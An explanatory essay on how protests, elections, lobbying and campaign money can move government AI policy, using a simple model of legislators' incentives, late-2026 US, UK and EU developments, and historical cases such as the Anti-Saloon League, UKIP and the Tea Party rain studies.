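# How protest, votes and campaign money can change a government's AI policy

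## What decides a government's AI policy?

Governments make AI policy by passing laws, issuing orders to their agencies, making agreements with companies or other states, or leaving things alone. The most contested policies concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that train them. Some researchers, campaigners and heads of government fear that these models will enable serious cyberattacks or escape human control. Some also see an existential risk, meaning a risk that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Others think these dangers are remote or manageable, and worry more about rules that would hold back a useful technology.

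People outside government can try to change its AI policy by marching, writing to their legislators, voting, or giving money to candidates. Their success depends on who holds the formal power to decide and what those office-holders stand to gain or lose.

### Who formally decides

In the United States, a federal law needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate before a final vote. If the president vetoes a bill, Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. A stage where one body can block a decision is called a veto point. The American system has many veto points, which favours those who want to keep current policy, because a bill's opponents need to win at only one of them.

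Legislators can sometimes get around obstacles in Congress. Tax and spending measures can pass the Senate by simple majority. In 2025 Republicans tried to use this route to freeze state AI laws, but the Senate removed the freeze. Members can also attach a measure to a bill that Congress is under strong pressure to pass. In November 2026 members of both parties were trying to write limits on AI chip sales to China into the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

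The president can act alone through executive orders, but these are instructions to federal agencies and cannot repeal a state's law. Donald Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws therefore told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast noted in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that a year later the administration still had no statute supporting its campaign.

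Presidents can also bargain with companies. In September 2026 Trump and six AI and chip firms signed a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that its terms in effect told the firms to carry on and police themselves. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the firms have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by the end of January.

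Each US state can write its own AI laws unless a federal rule overrides them, which is called preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 that became law, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Britain has far fewer veto points. The party with a majority in the House of Commons normally forms the government, the rules of the House give government business priority on most days, and the House of Lords can usually delay a bill by about a year but cannot kill it. A prime minister with a secure majority can therefore very probably pass a frontier AI law, while Members of Parliament almost certainly cannot pass one against the government's wishes. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, seven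 of whose eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session in its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It also wanted a regulator with legal power to halt high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. By convention ministers must reply to such a committee, but they do not have to introduce the bill it asks for.

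The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, which the elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must both approve. On most subjects the Council needs the votes of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population, so a few large countries together can stop a proposal. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks and report serious incidents. Campaigners in the EU can therefore try to defend and tighten an existing law, while British campaigners are still asking for one.

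### What politicians respond to

Someone with the power to change AI policy still needs a reason to do so. Most elected politicians want to keep their seats, so they care whether a position will lose them votes. They need campaign money and their party's goodwill. They also care about their reputations, and no minister wants to be known for ignoring a warning. Because frontier AI is so technical, they depend heavily on advisers.

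Party pressure can outweigh support within a legislature. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. Then the White House, also Republican, wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) credits the letter with helping to stop the bill. That seems fair, though state senators may have had objections of their own. The dispute did not stop Fiefia from unseating a sitting Republican state senator in June, by 69.5% to 30.5%, though AI may have had little to do with that result.

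Competition over which committee handles AI also matters. After the November 2026 elections, some Democrats who were about to lead US House committees lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would have taken work away from their committees.

The influence of advisers is easiest to see in Britain. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026. It said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but warned that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, as IBTimes UK reported in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. On 30 November Burnham gave a group of senior MPs much the same warning and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He had also telephoned or met the heads of two AI companies that weekend, so he was hearing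 about the technology from firms that a law would regulate. It is hard to say how much the letter itself influenced him, because two days before the announcement the work and pensions ministry had disclosed a cyberattack. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham suggests that the attackers used AI tools.

Governments can also lose interest in AI safety without a comparable change in the technology. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023. By early 2025 the same series of meetings had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition as possible causes.

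### Why majority opinion is not enough

In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September 2026, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development. But AI ranked lower than several other issues two weeks later, when the AP-NORC survey asked 1,119 adults which issues mattered most to their vote: the economy drew 85%, the cost of living 84%, health care 69%, the war with Iran 64%, and AI 35% (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Gallup's polling also put the economy, health care and the war at the top (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

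The gap between 86% and 35% is the difference between opinion, meaning which side voters take on an issue, and salience, meaning how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. Voters choose between candidates who each hold many positions, so someone who favours AI audits but votes on grocery prices will not abandon a candidate over audits.

A representative can lose votes by backing a popular law if its opponents care about it more than its supporters do. Suppose that in a district of 100,000 voters, 86,000 favour an AI safety law and 14,000 oppose it, and that one supporter in a hundred and one opponent in ten would switch votes over it. A representative who votes for the law gains 860 votes and loses 1,400. If one supporter in fifty would switch, the representative would gain 1,720 votes, more than the number lost. Campaigners can therefore gain more from making existing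 supporters care than from winning new ones, at least where most voters already agree with them.

In one exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs, a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is higher than AP-NORC's 35%, but the figures are not directly comparable. The exit poll covered people who had voted rather than all adults, and its question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for other reasons, such as their use of electricity and water. Most Republican voters did not want a data centre in their area either, but they mostly voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This is what we would expect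 if the issue mattered little to their vote, though they would also have had no reason to switch if the Republican candidates opposed data centres too. The exit polls are decent evidence that AI has become an election issue in some form, but much weaker evidence that voters would punish a senator over the auditing of frontier models.

Governments can still make AI policy when voters pay little attention to AI. Politicians are then free to follow their party, donors or advisers, who sometimes push for safety. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 without much public demand for one.

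### What the two sides ask for

The most ambitious demand is a pause in training more capable frontier models, usually by international treaty. The campaign group PauseAI wants the pause to last until developers know how to proceed safely and under democratic control. Its best argument for a treaty is that any company or country that stopped alone would give rivals the lead, so all of them would have to stop together. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as precedents. Neither is a close match, since industry found substitutes for CFCs and no government expected blinding lasers to decide its economic future. PauseAI acknowledges that economic and strategic interests might still lead politicians who understood the risks to refuse to slow down.

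In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a domestic version, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

A more modest demand is for laws that require independent audits and incident reports. The argument for them is that developers currently check their own models. Developers assured the British committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee heard that each company applies its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether it has met it. The leading American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in summer 2026. It covers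 developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs reach. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".

Campaigners also ask Congress not to preempt state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a debate in which Fiefia argued that states have acted because Congress has not, and that they can test rules for others to copy. He said a proposed three-year freeze on state laws would be "a lifetime in AI". He would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

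Opponents of stricter rules want one light national standard. At the same debate, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, accepted that AI needs more oversight but objected to fifty versions of it. His strongest example was a real contradiction in some laws, which require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. He argued that such costs hurt small firms most and that these firms may withdraw from difficult states. This is a good argument about consumer rules that reach thousands of businesses, but it applies less well to frontier safety laws, because the FRONTIER Act's threshold leaves small firms out. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the association's own assumptions.

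A possible compromise is floor preemption, a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in place. Trahan proposed this in November for the FRONTIER Act, which originally barred new state duties on developers in the areas it covers. A federal floor would address much of the campaigners' objection, but industry would still face different rules in any state that went further.

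### The main groups

- PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers in many countries to protest and lobby for a treaty.
- PauseAI US is a separate American organisation with the same central demand, and concentrates on Washington and on local groups.
- Stop AI, from the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices.
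- Stop the AI Race organises marches to AI companies' offices and asks their chief executives to commit to a pause if their rivals do the same.
- ControlAI, which started in Britain, campaigns against superintelligence, largely by briefing legislators in person.
- Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates; technology investors and executives fund it to support candidates who favour a light national standard.
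- Public First, which two former members of Congress from opposite parties founded, backs candidates who favour AI safeguards and has taken money from the AI company Anthropic.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Even if Trump is willing to sign an ordinary AI bill, they will need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that end debate in the Senate. If he vetoes it, an override with every member voting would take 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* (Reuters) reports that Trump reminded reporters the morning after the election that he has "the power of the veto". Some AI-related measures do have Republican support. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance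 a bill on federal permits that includes protections for electricity customers against the cost of data centres. Support for frontier safety legislation looks less settled. Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act, and she may go ahead without him.

Britain has no law on frontier AI, and the AI Security Institute can test models only with their developers' cooperation. Burnham has promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants an international agreement on human control, incident reporting and independent checks. Downing Street's account of his plans includes no frontier AI bill. The government does plan to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let it gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Miller objects in *Cyber security*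 that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. He works for a company that sells AI security, but the Commons committee also wants to close this gap.

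## How can a group with little formal power make a government want to act?

Campaign groups cannot pass laws, so they try to change what legislators expect to gain or lose by passing them. A simple model treats a legislator's decision as a sum. She acts when

qS > O + M

where S is the number of voters who say they will switch sides unless she acts, q is the share of them she believes, O is the number of votes she would lose by acting, and M is the number of further votes that her opponents' money could move.

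Suppose 5,000 people tell their representative that they will vote against her unless she backs an AI safety law, and she expects to lose 1,500 votes (O + M) if she backs it. If she believes a fifth of them (q = 0.2), she expects to lose only 1,000 votes by refusing, so she refuses. If she believes half of them, she expects to lose 2,500 by refusing, so she backs the law. She switches once q passes 0.3. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.5 has the same effect on her expected losses as growing the group from 5,000 members to 12,500, so a small group can have more influence than a large one if legislators are more likely to believe its members.

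The model is crude. Few legislators count this carefully, and the model leaves out their convictions, parties and reputations. It also treats every vote as equally valuable, when votes matter more in close races. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a seat with two candidates. If the result is 51–49, the winner leads by 6,000 votes. Each person who switches from the winner to the loser cuts that lead by two votes, so 3,001 switchers would overturn it. At 60–40 the lead is 60,000, and overturning it would take 30,001 switchers. A supporter of the winner who stays at home cuts the lead by only one vote.

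If the representative above holds her seat by 51–49 and refuses to back the law, she loses by 4,000 votes if all 5,000 voters follow through. If she backs it and loses 1,500 votes to her rival, she still wins by 3,000. At 60–40 she wins either way, so she can please her party or her donors instead. Most seats in the US House are safe for one party, so a group whose supporters live mainly in those seats may have little influence through general elections. Its best chance in a safe seat is often the primary, the election in which a party picks its candidate, because far fewer people vote. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) win their seats by proportional representation, so the threat of losing votes there falls mainly on parties.

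### Why most supporters never make the threat

In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of why people often don't campaign for laws that would benefit them. Everyone benefits from a good law whether or not they campaigned for it, and one more letter almost never decides whether it passes. Each person therefore does best by leaving the work to others, and the larger the group, the less any one member's effort matters. But if a rule would cost a company $100 million, spending $2 million on lobbyists pays off as long as it cuts the chance of the rule by more than two percentage points. A citizen who values the same rule at $100 and her evening at $20 would have to think that one evening of letter-writing raised the rule's chances by more than 20 points to make it worthwhile.

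Olson's remedy was to offer members something that non-members cannot have, as a trade union does when it represents them in disputes. AI campaigns can offer little of this kind, yet some people join them anyway, and friendship may be part of the reason. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes draw on a study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 project to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, and much less in the strength of their convictions. This is one reason PauseAI, which Fournes runs, puts its effort into local groups whose members train one another.

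Many people can worry about an issue while very few act on it. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, recalled a politician's staff claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found this implausible because surveys at the time showed that four-fifths of people were worried about AI's harms. But Olson's theory predicts this kind of silence even when concern is widespread.

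### Why costly action is more believable

Legislators can learn from polls which side voters take, but it is harder to learn how much voters care, because people who want something have a reason to exaggerate. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill, 2022) shows how voters can credibly signal how much they care by giving up time, money or comfort.

In Hill's model, two candidates who want only to win votes face three voters. Two of the voters prefer one policy and the third prefers another. The candidates know which policy each voter prefers, but not how strongly. A voter who gets her way gains 1 if she cares a little and a larger amount, say 6, if she cares a lot. Candidates do best by siding with the lone voter when they think she cares at least as much as the other two combined.

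Now suppose each voter has one chance in four of caring a lot. Without further information, the candidates side with the majority. The lone voter can win them over only if both of the others care little, and the chance of this is 9 in 16, or about 0.56. If she cares little herself, her expected gain from passing for someone who cares a lot is 0.56 × 1, so an action that costs 0.56 is not worth taking. If she does care a lot, her expected gain is 3.4 and the action still costs 0.56. Candidates who see her take the action can therefore conclude that she cares a lot, so the cost of the action raises q in the inequality.

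Hill does not solve Olson's problem, because in a large electorate each voter would again prefer to leave the effort to others. Hill restores the result by assuming that candidates will not believe a group cares unless every member acts, which no real politician could require. In the model, a group's sacrifices also leave the majority worse off. In Hill's three-voter case, they raise total welfare only if the intense voters care more than five times as much as the others. It is unclear whether people worried about AI catastrophe care that much more than people who want cheaper services, though many of the worried would say they do.

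Protest can also give a leader information relevant to a decision that citizens have and the leader lacks. In Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), the leader subtracts the extremists who would have protested whatever they knew, and changes policy if the number of remaining moderates passes a threshold. If 10,000 people march and the leader expects 9,000 of them at any march on the subject, only the other 1,000 give the leader new information. A smaller march by people who have never protested before may therefore have more effect. Lohmann's *Competitive Political Action* adds that a rational policymaker also allows for one side finding it easier to turn out, so the side that protests more does not necessarily win.

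These models raise a problem for mass emailing. PauseAI's tool Activoice lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. da Rui and Fournes argue that representatives care less about the prose of such messages than about their volume and the time constituents took to work out whom to write to and what to say. But Activoice does most of that work for the sender. Once legislators learn this, they should believe a smaller share of the senders. The tool may still be worthwhile if it draws in many people who would otherwise have done nothing, since a fall in q matters less when S rises enough, but whether it draws in enough of them is an empirical question.

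### What makes a threat or a promise work

A representative who accepts that 5,000 people care intensely has an electoral reason to give way only if she also believes that their votes depend on hers. Giving way gains her nothing if they would support her anyway, or would oppose her anyway because they dislike her party. S therefore includes only people whose votes depend on hers, usually far fewer people than belong to the group.

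Threats are also hard to carry out when the rival candidate is worse. A voter who wants AI audits hurts her own cause if she punishes a lukewarm supporter of audits by helping to elect an opponent of them. She may still be right to do it if other politicians notice and take the next threat more seriously, which makes it more sensible for groups that fight many elections than for those that expect to fight only one. Promises of support are hard to trust, because a legislator who has already voted the right way cannot make the group repay her, and it may move on to its next demand. To carry out a threat or keep a promise, the group needs to know what the legislator did, which is easy after a recorded vote and difficult when a bill dies quietly in committee.

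US gun control offers some evidence that legislators respond in this way. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, around 90% of Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers, but the proposal failed in the Senate, partly because it needed 60 votes rather than a simple majority and got 54. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2013), in *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation*, argue that it also failed because gun owners cared more about the issue than supporters of checks did. They found that senators were more likely to vote with the gun lobby as their own re-election approached, and that only Democrats shifted in this way. This pattern would be hard to explain if senators were only following their convictions.

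*The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) sets out the conditions under which politicians vote as they like early in a term and follow single-issue minorities near its end. A campaign for AI safety laws would therefore do well to make its threats when an election is close. *How Elections Matter* (List and Sturm, 2006) found that electoral incentives strongly affect environmental policy in the US states, although many people think lobbying largely settles such secondary issues. AI safety was still a secondary issue for most voters in 2026, so this finding is mildly encouraging for campaigners, though electoral pressure would help a determined group of opponents just as much.

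### Why business prefers a quiet issue

Opponents of regulation can avoid these threats if no one is paying attention. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) studied the rules on corporate takeovers, which matter enormously to managers but hardly at all to most voters, and concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) argues that managers get their way on such subjects through skilled lobbying and the deference of legislators, and that campaign donations matter much less. The inequality leaves out this kind of influence, since M counts only votes that money can move. When an issue is quiet, S is close to zero, so a legislator risks little by taking the companies' advice.

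Some evidence from the United States supports this. American Affairs describes Mark Smith's study of more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. But businesses mostly act together on prominent issues, so the finding shows that they are weak when voters are watching, and we can learn little from it about how strong they are on issues that get less attention.

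Business can still win when an issue gets wide publicity. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, compares several Swiss referendums. Voters approved limits on executive pay despite united opposition from business groups, but they rejected an inheritance tax after business groups persuaded much of the press that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. Governments may also need a company's investment, whatever voters want. Irish governments of different parties kept much the same bargain with American technology firms for decades. A country that hopes to attract AI companies has a similar reason to treat them leniently, and that reason may remain even after a noisy campaign.

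### The Anti-Saloon League

Two campaigns with few or no seats in a national legislature are a useful test of the theory because they got much of what they wanted. The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, campaigned to end the sale of alcohol. The older Prohibition Party ran its own candidates and never won much more than 2% of the vote for president. The League ran none, and instead offered its supporters' votes to any Republican or Democrat who would vote against alcohol, even one who drank. Protestant churches gave it money, members and a weekly audience. Because these congregations already existed, the League avoided most of Olson's problem.

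In 1905 the Anti-Saloon League set out to defeat Myron Herrick, Ohio's Republican governor, who had weakened a bill that let local areas ban saloons. Herrick lost, while other Republicans on the statewide ballot won. Thousands of voters had probably split their ticket over one issue, and politicians outside Ohio had more reason to take the League's threats seriously. In 1914 the House of Representatives voted 197 to 190 for a constitutional ban on alcohol, short of the two-thirds it needed. After the 1916 elections, enough members supported the ban to pass it. Congress did so in December 1917, and the states ratified it by January 1919.

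There are several other explanations. The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, which made saving grain a patriotic duty and turned people against German-American brewers. The federal income tax of 1913 had made Congress less dependent on alcohol taxes, which had supplied roughly a third of federal revenue. Women's organisations had campaigned against drink since the 1870s, and about half the states had already gone dry. Herrick had other troubles, including his links with an unpopular party boss in Cincinnati.

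The war cannot explain the 1914 vote or the 1916 elections, which came before American entry, though it probably sped up ratification. The income tax is harder to rule out as a cause, because it came first and removed a strong reason to refuse prohibition. The League probably turned existing sympathy into votes in Congress much sooner than would otherwise have happened. It is less likely that the League could have imposed prohibition on a hostile country, and the country repealed the ban in 1933 after opinion turned.

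### UKIP and the Brexit referendum

The UK Independence Party (UKIP) formed in 1993 to take Britain out of the European Union. It had never won a seat at a general election when David Cameron, the Conservative prime minister, promised a referendum on membership in January 2013. Each British constituency elects only the candidate with the most votes, so if a few thousand Conservative voters moved to UKIP in a close seat, Labour could win it. At the 2015 election UKIP won 12.6% of the vote and one seat. The Conservatives won a majority, Cameron held the referendum in June 2016, and 52% voted to leave.

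Cameron also faced pressure from inside his party. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs had defied him to vote for a referendum, and many of them had disliked the EU long before UKIP mattered. The eurozone crisis had made new European treaties seem likely. Cameron may also have expected to need another coalition with the pro-European Liberal Democrats, who would have given him an excuse to drop the promise. These causes are hard to separate from UKIP's influence, because Conservative MPs were partly motivated by fear of UKIP in their own constituencies. UKIP probably made the promise come earlier and harder to abandon, but without a large Eurosceptic wing in the governing party it might have achieved very little.

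Cameron's promise did not end UKIP's challenge either. The party came first in Britain's 2014 European elections, with about 27% of the vote. It wanted to leave the EU, so its threat did not depend on whether he offered a referendum, and he got less in return than the inequality would suggest. The referendum result needs a separate explanation. Conservative and Labour politicians led the main Leave campaign, and Culpepper notes that British business could not take a single position, because large banks and manufacturers mostly backed membership while smaller firms were divided. Several newspapers had also long opposed the EU for their own reasons.

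Both cases are successes, which people remember more than failures. In 1997 the Referendum Party, which had a rich founder and a very similar demand to UKIP's, won about 800,000 votes and no seats. Britain did not vote on EU membership for another nineteen years, though by the 1997 election both main parties had promised a vote on joining the euro. The evidence suggests that this kind of pressure sometimes works when a large part of the public or of a governing party is already sympathetic, and that it tends to be slow. The League took 24 years to get its amendment through Congress, and UKIP took 20 to get the promise of a referendum.

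### What AI campaigners think is missing

da Rui and Fournes apply much the same theory to AI. They imagine an MEP who hears an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk, believes it, and does nothing. Acting would mean a fight with an industry that her government wants to attract, and none of her voters write to her about the subject. They say they saw this first-hand in February 2026, at a conference PauseAI held at the European Parliament. Saskia Bricmont, a real MEP, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. This is thin evidence. Asking for public support can be a polite way of saying no, and da Rui and Fournes were raising money to build exactly the constituency that Bricmont said she lacked.

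They want a constituency that politicians "can see and count", whose members repeat one clear demand and will remember it at an election. PauseAI sees protests mainly as a way to show how large and serious this constituency is. They also argue that such a constituency would make politicians less afraid of looking foolish. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares an early supporter of AI safety to a fund manager who bets against the market. Clients leave a manager who loses alone, but one who loses along with everybody else can blame the market. Similarly, a politician with a visible movement behind her would not be alone if she turned out to be wrong. This seems right, and the inequality leaves it out.

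They concede that governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency demanding it, but reply that companies and governments have far stronger reasons to carry on with AI. This is a good answer, since no industry or great power had comparable hopes for cloned humans. Their timetable is less convincing. Fournes is more than 80% confident that with ten times its resources PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. But the League and UKIP both took far longer, though a shocking event could speed things up. PauseAI has also set several conditions for a treaty that domestic pressure alone would not meet.

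One commenter on the post relayed a different worry, that others would take over the movement. A government under pressure may want to act, but not in the way the campaigners ask. The example in that discussion was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up in 1887 to regulate the railways and which, on a common account, the railways came to control. da Rui replied that a clear demand and careful drafting make this harder. That should help, but a politician who must satisfy 5,000 voters will look for the action that satisfies them at the lowest cost in O and M. A voluntary accord like the one six AI and chip firms signed in September 2026 keeps that cost low, at least if most of those voters don't read it closely.

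Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French think tank CeSIA, thinks the larger problem is that too few policymakers believe the danger is real. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) describes two "funnels" through which political will might grow. In the first, policymakers learn that serious people worry about the danger, become convinced themselves, push for safety, and finally push for it even when doing so harms their own interests. In the second, public attention makes it politically damaging to do nothing. Segerie says that both matter and that the first has barely started.

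He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums did not know that serious people see a large problem. He thinks most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress (about 7%) had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over it, and he counted roughly three who would push for safety even if it harmed their own interests. He also cites a count of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. This is roughly what we would expect from Culpepper's work on quiet politics.

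The two accounts differ over the typical policymaker. Da Rui and Fournes think she has heard the argument, accepts it and is waiting for a reason to act, while Segerie thinks she has never heard it. Each side supplies what it says is missing, as Segerie admits of himself. They may also be generalising from different people, since politicians who attend a PauseAI conference are much more likely to have heard the case already than officials at a UN meeting. PauseAI has not always held its present view. Its *Theory of Change* page attributes the core problem to politicians' lack of information and "emotional internalization", which is closer to Segerie's account.

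We can fit both into the inequality by adding a term for belief, B, the number of votes a legislator would give up to do what she thinks is right:

qS + B > O + M

With 5,000 supporters and q at 0.2, the representative from the first example was 500 votes short. If she thinks the law might prevent a catastrophe, she may accept that loss, while a colleague who thinks the danger is science fiction will not. A legislator's belief can make up for weak support among voters. Strong support can also move a legislator who has no particular belief. Many of the people Segerie has in mind, such as advisers and civil servants, never face an election, so their beliefs matter much more. Belief also matters after a law passes. He worries that the EU might not impose meaningful penalties under its AI Act, since voters stop paying attention to enforcement.

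Segerie wrote in July 2026, and his account is probably slightly out of date. Andy Burnham's warning to senior MPs in November puts him well past the first stage of the belief funnel, but he has not announced a frontier AI bill. This fits da Rui and Fournes's view that belief is not enough, although Burnham may simply think an international agreement would work better.

The two funnels may also be less separate than Segerie suggests. Rasmusen (1993) argues that a costly protest can work even when it contains no information, because it gets a politician to take the issue seriously enough to study it. On this view, marchers only need to make a minister curious or worried enough to ask her advisers about AI risk, even if they don't explain it to her or threaten her seat. What happens next depends on what the advisers believe.

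## Does protest change policy? Evidence from other movements

It is hard to tell what a protest achieved, because protests tend to grow when public opinion is already shifting. If 100,000 people march for a law and the legislature passes it three months later, the march may have moved the legislators, or rising public concern may have caused both the march and the law. Comparing towns has a similar problem, because those with the largest rallies usually had the most supporters before anybody marched and would probably have voted differently from other towns anyway.

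Ideally, researchers would choose at random which towns got a large protest. Rain is the closest available substitute because it keeps people at home, and whether a county gets rain on a particular day is unrelated to its politics, once researchers account for some places being wetter than others. If counties with and without rain on the day of the rallies voted alike before it and differently afterward, the rallies are a likely cause. Statisticians call rain an instrumental variable here, meaning it changes the size of the protest but should not affect later politics in any other way.

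### The Tea Party rallies

The Tea Party was an American conservative movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns, it held more than 500 rallies, which drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people in total. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared 588 counties where at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day with 2,170 where less fell. The two groups had voted similarly in 2006 and 2008.

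Rain cut the share of a county's population that protested by 0.082 percentage points, about half the average turnout. It also cut the share of the population that voted Republican in the November 2010 House elections by 1.04 points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a little over 12 Republican votes per protester. By the same method, an extra 0.1% of the population at a rally raised the Republican share of the vote by about 1.9 points.

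Twelve votes is a lot to gain from one person attending a rally for an afternoon. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked mainly by building a movement, because people met there and went on to organise together. Compared with rainy counties, those that stayed dry on the day of the rallies had about 13% more local organisers a year later, gave 14% more to a Tea Party fund in 2010, and held rallies roughly twice as large on the next tax day. These results fit poorly with Lohmann's signalling model, in which a march works by giving a leader information. A leader who knew it had rained could allow for that and should have learned what voters thought within a year or so, so the effects should have faded, but they did not. However, real politicians may not correct for the weather.

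The rallies seem to have affected legislators too. In 2010, representatives from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union, a lobby group, used to rate them. Democratic incumbents in dry districts were also about nine percentage points more likely to retire. But although Tea Party supporters had fought the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-care law, since the summer of 2009, Congress passed it in March 2010.

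The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Dividing by attendance works only if rain affected votes solely through attendance. If rain also made the rallies duller for those who came, or kept television crews away, the method overstates each protester's effect, as Madestam and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that the rallies brought Republicans between 3.2 and 5.8 million extra votes nationally, or about seven per protester rather than twelve. The Republican lead in the national House vote was about 5.8 million, so the rallies would explain at least half of it. That is hard to believe, because voters tend to punish the president's party anyway in a midterm election with unemployment near 10%.

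They also reran the analysis using rainfall on 627 April days between 1980 and 2008 without such rallies. Rain on those days should not predict how counties voted in 2010, but on 9.1% of them it appeared to have a larger effect on the Republican vote share than rain on the day of the rallies. If we count only effects in the expected direction, the figure is 3.7%. The link between the rallies and the votes could therefore be chance, though it probably isn't. The evidence that rain shrank the rallies is much stronger, with a corresponding figure of 1%.

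### Civil-rights protest and the 1968 election

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied Black-led protest in the United States from 1960 to 1972 and found that its effect on votes depended on whether the protesters used violence. He compared counties within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before a presidential election with counties farther away. Nonviolent protest added 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points to the vote share of the Democrats, by then the party of civil rights. Protests in which the protesters used violence lowered that share by 2.2 to 5.4 points in similar comparisons.

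Wasow then used rain to check the result for violent protest. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, there were 137 violent protests, about 95% of them within a week. Among counties that were at least 90% white, those with more rain that week, which made violence less likely, voted more Democratic in November. The estimates imply that a nearby violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rain in the days before the assassination, or later in April, had no clear relationship with the vote, which makes it less likely that other differences between rainy and dry counties explain the result.

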